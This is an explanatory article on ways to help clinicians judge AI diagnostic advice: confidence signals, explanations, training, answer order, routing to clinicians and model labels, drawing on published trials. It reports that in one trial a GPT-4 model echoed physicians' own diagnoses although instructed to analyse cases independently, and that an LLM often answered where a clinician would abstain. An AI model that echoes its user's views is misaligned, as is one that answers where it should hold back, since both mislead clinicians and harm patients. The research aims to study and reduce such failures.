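The signal reduces total errors by about 12 but increases confident errors by 8. Patients are worse off with the signal if a confident error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as one marked red. The man with the headache would be worse off if the signal marked the LLM's reply green.

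An LLM could instead decline to answer when it lacks the information it needs. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes a test of an LLM on medical questions that researchers had altered. For 49 of them, annotators judged whether a clinician would answer or hold back, which meant deferring, asking for more information or ordering tests. They thought a clinician would hold back on 38. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

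When the model abstained, it was usually right to do so. But when it answered, that was almost no indication that a clinician would have answered too. Annotators thought a clinician would have held back on 33 of the 42 questions it answered (79%), about the same share as in the whole set (78%). The test doesn't give an error rate, because the questions were deliberately awkward and a model can guess correctly where a careful clinician would decline. But it suggests that a doctor should not take a direct answer as a sign that the case is clear.

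Clinicians may not read a confidence signal as its designers intend. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use several kinds of decision support on complex vignettes. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language. With a chatbot, they tended to scan the output, pick out a single detail that confirmed their view and move on. A traffic-light signal avoids percentages, but a green light would be easy to pick out as confirmation in the same way.

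### Explanations

An explanation that shows a clinician when an AI has based its answer on the wrong thing could help her reject that answer and anticipate errors with similar patients. A 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan tested this under favourable conditions, because the researchers had built the faults into the AI and the explanations showed them.

In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. Some models made reasonable predictions, but the researchers had trained others to be biased. For example, one gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood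 of pneumonia.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which marks the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced the prediction. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table shows how clinicians' diagnostic accuracy changed from a baseline of about 73% without AI.

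| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the difference of about 2 points between the columns could easily be due to chance. The trial gives no good reason to expect a useful effect, but it doesn't rule one out, because the confidence interval extends to an improvement of 7.2 points, or nearly two-thirds of the loss.

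To use such a map, a doctor has to notice that it highlights bone, then work out that the model is treating weak bones as a sign of age and age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in people over 80" would be much easier to use. But someone could write it only after discovering the bias, and by then it would be better to correct the model.

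Such biases also arise without deliberate tampering. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior researchers, gives the example of training data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from such data that being female lowers the risk. A clinician who also tends to underdiagnose it in women would see nothing odd in the prediction.

Other work on heat maps is no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians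 said that they understood and trusted heat maps. If the maps don't help clinicians find errors, clinicians may trust the AI more without knowing when it is wrong.

LLMs explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to read and believe than a patch of colour on an X-ray. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, such explanations swayed lay people towards the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) adds that the explanations often made lay people more confident in those wrong answers.

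For the primary care physicians in that study, an AI prediction alone raised accuracy by 25.8 points, while a prediction with an LLM explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations may not have lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that they improved it. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, neither of which the study allowed, so this benefit might matter more in a clinic than in the experiment.

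The form of the explanation may also affect how critically people read it. In the sessions run by Rahdari and colleagues, clinicians compared and criticised the AI's reasoning more readily when a visual display laid it out than when they read it as conversation. They also engaged more deeply when the LLM played a specialist and they had to write it a formal clinical note. The researchers observed a dozen people and did not test whether the extra engagement helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

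### Training

A course can teach clinicians what kinds of errors LLMs generally make, such as inventing references or leaving things out. It is less likely to cover where their own hospital's tool fails, and it cannot identify which individual answers are wrong.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty physicians first took AI training that included instruction on LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned them to diagnose up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources and an LLM.

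| | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Average score with conventional resources only | 42.6% |
| Average score with an LLM as well | 71.4% |
| Adjusted gain from access to the LLM | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Lead of the LLM alone over physicians who used it | 11.5 points (5.5 to 17.5) |

Fifty-eight physicians finished the trial. The LLM users spent about as long on each case as the others, so the gain did not come from extra time.

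This is a large effect. Every participant had the training and only access to the LLM was randomized, so the trial shows how access to the LLM affected trained physicians. It did not test the training itself, although the researchers present the result as support for AI education.

A comparison with the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues only partly fills the gap. In that trial, physicians without special training gained only about an eighth of what they would have gained by copying GPT-4's answers, whereas the Pakistani physicians gained about 70% (27.5 of 39 points). Training may explain some of this difference, but the control group in the United States scored 74%, compared with 43% in Pakistan, and physicians who find the cases harder have more reason to accept help.

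Accepting more advice also doesn't mean accepting the right advice. The same research group later found that planted errors misled physicians with similar training. Both results would fit with training, or simply greater need, making people follow the LLM more often without making them much better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to receive the training or not, give everyone a mix of right and wrong advice, and measure how often each group accepts each kind.

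### Who answers first

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. A disagreement can alert her to an error in that case, but she doesn't learn the AI's error rate or pattern of errors from working in this order. She also gets no warning when she and the AI make the same error.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, using the same six vignettes as Goh and colleagues. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a partner in diagnosis. In one group, physicians pasted in the case, read the model's diagnoses and recommended next steps, and then gave their own answers. In the other, physicians first answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the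 case independently, then produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the model's answer | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's answer first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

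Physicians did better than with conventional resources whether they saw the model's answer before or after giving their own, and the 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The trial had too few cases to detect a difference smaller than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect the patient most directly, physicians who saw the model's answer first did 8.9 points better. The researchers measured improvement among those who answered first against their original answers, so some of it may have come from looking at the case a second time.

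Having physicians answer first leaves a record of what the AI changed. After they saw the model's output, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points on the trial's four-point scale, and fell in 12, by a total of 13 points. The advice was therefore worth having on these six vignettes. But the researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored higher than either group, so physicians mostly gained points by agreeing with it. The trial therefore cannot show whether it is safer for physicians to answer before or after seeing the output when the model is wrong.

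Nearly all the physicians (96% to 97%) said that seeing the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of them had just made their answers worse, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the model had helped. There were exceptions, such as one physician who noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when his temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold. When the physician pointed this out, the model's next reply accepted the correction.

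An earlier experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists bears more directly on wrong advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore seems to make people more independent of the AI but no better at telling when it is wrong.

The model's independence was also a problem. The person who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the model seemed to echo the physicians' answers, although it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering them. After the trial, Everett and colleagues therefore drew the 58 cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, 29 from each group and all based on the same two vignettes. They counted how often the model's supposedly independent answer included everything on a physician's original list.

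| | Model answered first | Model answered second |
|---|---|---|
| Included all three of the physician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Included all of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The counts behind the first row are 1 of 29 cases and 14 of 29. Physicians who saw the model's answer first had not given independent answers, so the researchers compared that group's model output with the lists of physicians in the other group. The analysis was exploratory and covered only two vignettes, and another LLM judged which diagnoses matched. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

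The model listed five diagnoses and the physicians listed three, so it could include all of theirs and add two more. But telling the model to ignore the physician's opinion was evidently not enough to keep its answer independent. It would be more reliable for the software to save the physician's answer, send the model only the case, and then show both answers side by side.

### Handing the case to a clinician

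All these methods leave the clinician to decide when to doubt the AI. Routing gives that decision to software, which lets the AI answer some cases and sends the rest to a person. The clinician no longer needs to know the AI's error pattern, because the routing rule contains an estimate of it.

The idea that a system may decline to answer is more than a decade old. By 2020, Wilder and colleagues had trained a system to decide when to defer to pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes. CoDoC, a well-known version for medicine that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, uses an existing AI's confidence score to choose between the AI and a clinician.

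To build a simplified system of this kind, developers collect past cases for which they have the AI's score, a clinician's independent opinion and the correct answer. They group the cases by score and compare how often the AI and the clinicians were right in each group. The resulting rule assigns each group to whichever was more accurate. When a new patient arrives, the AI produces a score, and the software looks up its group and sends the case to the AI or a clinician. The developers also have to test the rule on cases they did not use to build it. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 chest X-rays, where a high score means that pneumonia is likely.

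| AI's score | X-rays | AI right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 600 | 98% | 95% | AI |
| 21 to 79 | 250 | 70% | 84% | Clinician |
| 80 to 100 | 150 | 94% | 90% | AI |

The AI alone would get 904 right and the clinicians alone 915. Under this rule, they would get 939 right together, and clinicians would read only a quarter of the X-rays. But in 21 of the 61 errors, the AI would be confidently wrong and no clinician would see the X-ray before anyone acted on the result.

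Researchers have reported similar results for several kinds of image. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, an AI made confident diagnoses of pneumonia in over half the test cases and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than the AI or the radiologists alone. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the AI was better at early scarring. The combined system left radiologists with 73.7% to 92.0% fewer cases to assess.

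The economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how to divide the work. They designed a system for radiologists and AI that accounted for the mistakes radiologists make when they use AI predictions. They found that unless those mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

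A hospital can also send cases to arbitration when the AI and a human reader disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, with an AI replacing one of two human readers. This cut human reading and gave comparable accuracy in some settings. Every photograph still needs a human reader, so this saves less reading than routing cases by the AI's confidence, but the reader may catch errors the AI makes with high confidence.

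Most calculations of what routing would achieve, including the invented one above, assume that a clinician who receives a case from the AI decides as she would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They asked 259 US clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using 45 real cases. Each clinician had three cases without AI and then six with it. In three of those six, at least one prediction was likely to mislead. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other, the software hid the misleading ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

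The routing was better than any real system could be, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. They also hid a few correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A hospital would have to choose which predictions to hide without knowing the diagnoses.

For conditions where the AI's predictions were likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only some of this loss. Clinicians also withheld needed treatment more often when the AI deferred than when they worked without AI, especially if they had not used AI in practice before. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment in these patients.

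The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it deferred. Some may still have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was unlikely, particularly when scores for the other two conditions appeared beside it. This is a guess, but it would explain why the errors were in one direction.

A modest effect of this kind can remove most of the benefit of routing. In the invented X-ray example, clinicians are right on 84% of the cases the AI hands over. If the message lowers that to 78%, the total number of right answers falls from 939 to 924. Below about 74%, the hospital would get more right answers by having clinicians read everything without AI.

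Routing is harder for LLMs, because an open question has no single score to look up, and a model may answer when it should hold back. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes between two ways a model can hold back, asking for more information about the patient and transferring the case to a clinician. Asking would often be more useful to the doctor with the headache patient, since she already has the case and gains little from having it returned to her. If the LLM asked whether the man's jaw hurt when he chewed, she could find out in a few seconds, and the question would remind her of arteritis.

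### Written labels

A model label is a short document that comes with an AI tool. It typically lists the tool's purpose, the patients whose data the developers used, how accurate the tool was in tests, and when not to use it. Clinicians can therefore learn the error rate from the label and, if it gives separate figures for different groups of patients, part of the error pattern, but it contains no information about individual answers.

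There is little evidence on whether clinicians use labels. The Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted much of this information but found three existing formats inadequate, and even clinicians who want a label may not read it in a busy clinic. The clinicians observed by Rahdari and colleagues disliked layered or nested screens, so they might well ignore a label that they had to open separately. The Danish experiment with stated accuracy figures suggests that even a label clinicians do read may not help much. Labels may be more useful to the executive buying the tool, who has time to compare the training population with the hospital's own patients.

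US policy has favoured disclosure, though not consistently. In its guidance, the FDA asks developers to make the logic of AI models transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. This may achieve little, because clinicians in the Michigan trial followed the biased models even though heat maps revealed the faulty logic. A 2024 federal rule required makers of certified medical record systems to give users label-like information about the predictive AI they supply, but in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing that requirement. A hospital would be safer writing the disclosures it needs into the purchase contract than depending on the rule.

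| Method | Knowledge supplied | Best evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure | Error rate | Danish physicians underused an AI's negative results despite knowing its accuracy | Does not show which answers to doubt |
| Confidence signal | Part of the error pattern, and a prompt to check a single answer | 72 physicians scored 7.6 points higher with a signal and an accuracy figure | Draws attention away from confident errors |
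| Explanation | Error pattern and single errors, in principle | Heat maps did not significantly reduce an 11.3-point loss from biased AI | Can make wrong answers more persuasive |
| Training | General error pattern | Trained physicians gained 27.5 points from an LLM, but there was no untrained group | May increase reliance without improving judgement |
| Clinician answers first | A disagreement that may expose a single error | Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between the two orders | Misses shared errors, and the model may echo the clinician |
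| Routing | Error pattern, built into the software | Jabbour and colleagues found that hiding wrong predictions partly restored accuracy | More undertreatment, and confident errors that no clinician sees |
| Written label | Error rate and sometimes part of the error pattern | Interviews about what clinicians want to know | Clinicians may not read it or know how to apply it |
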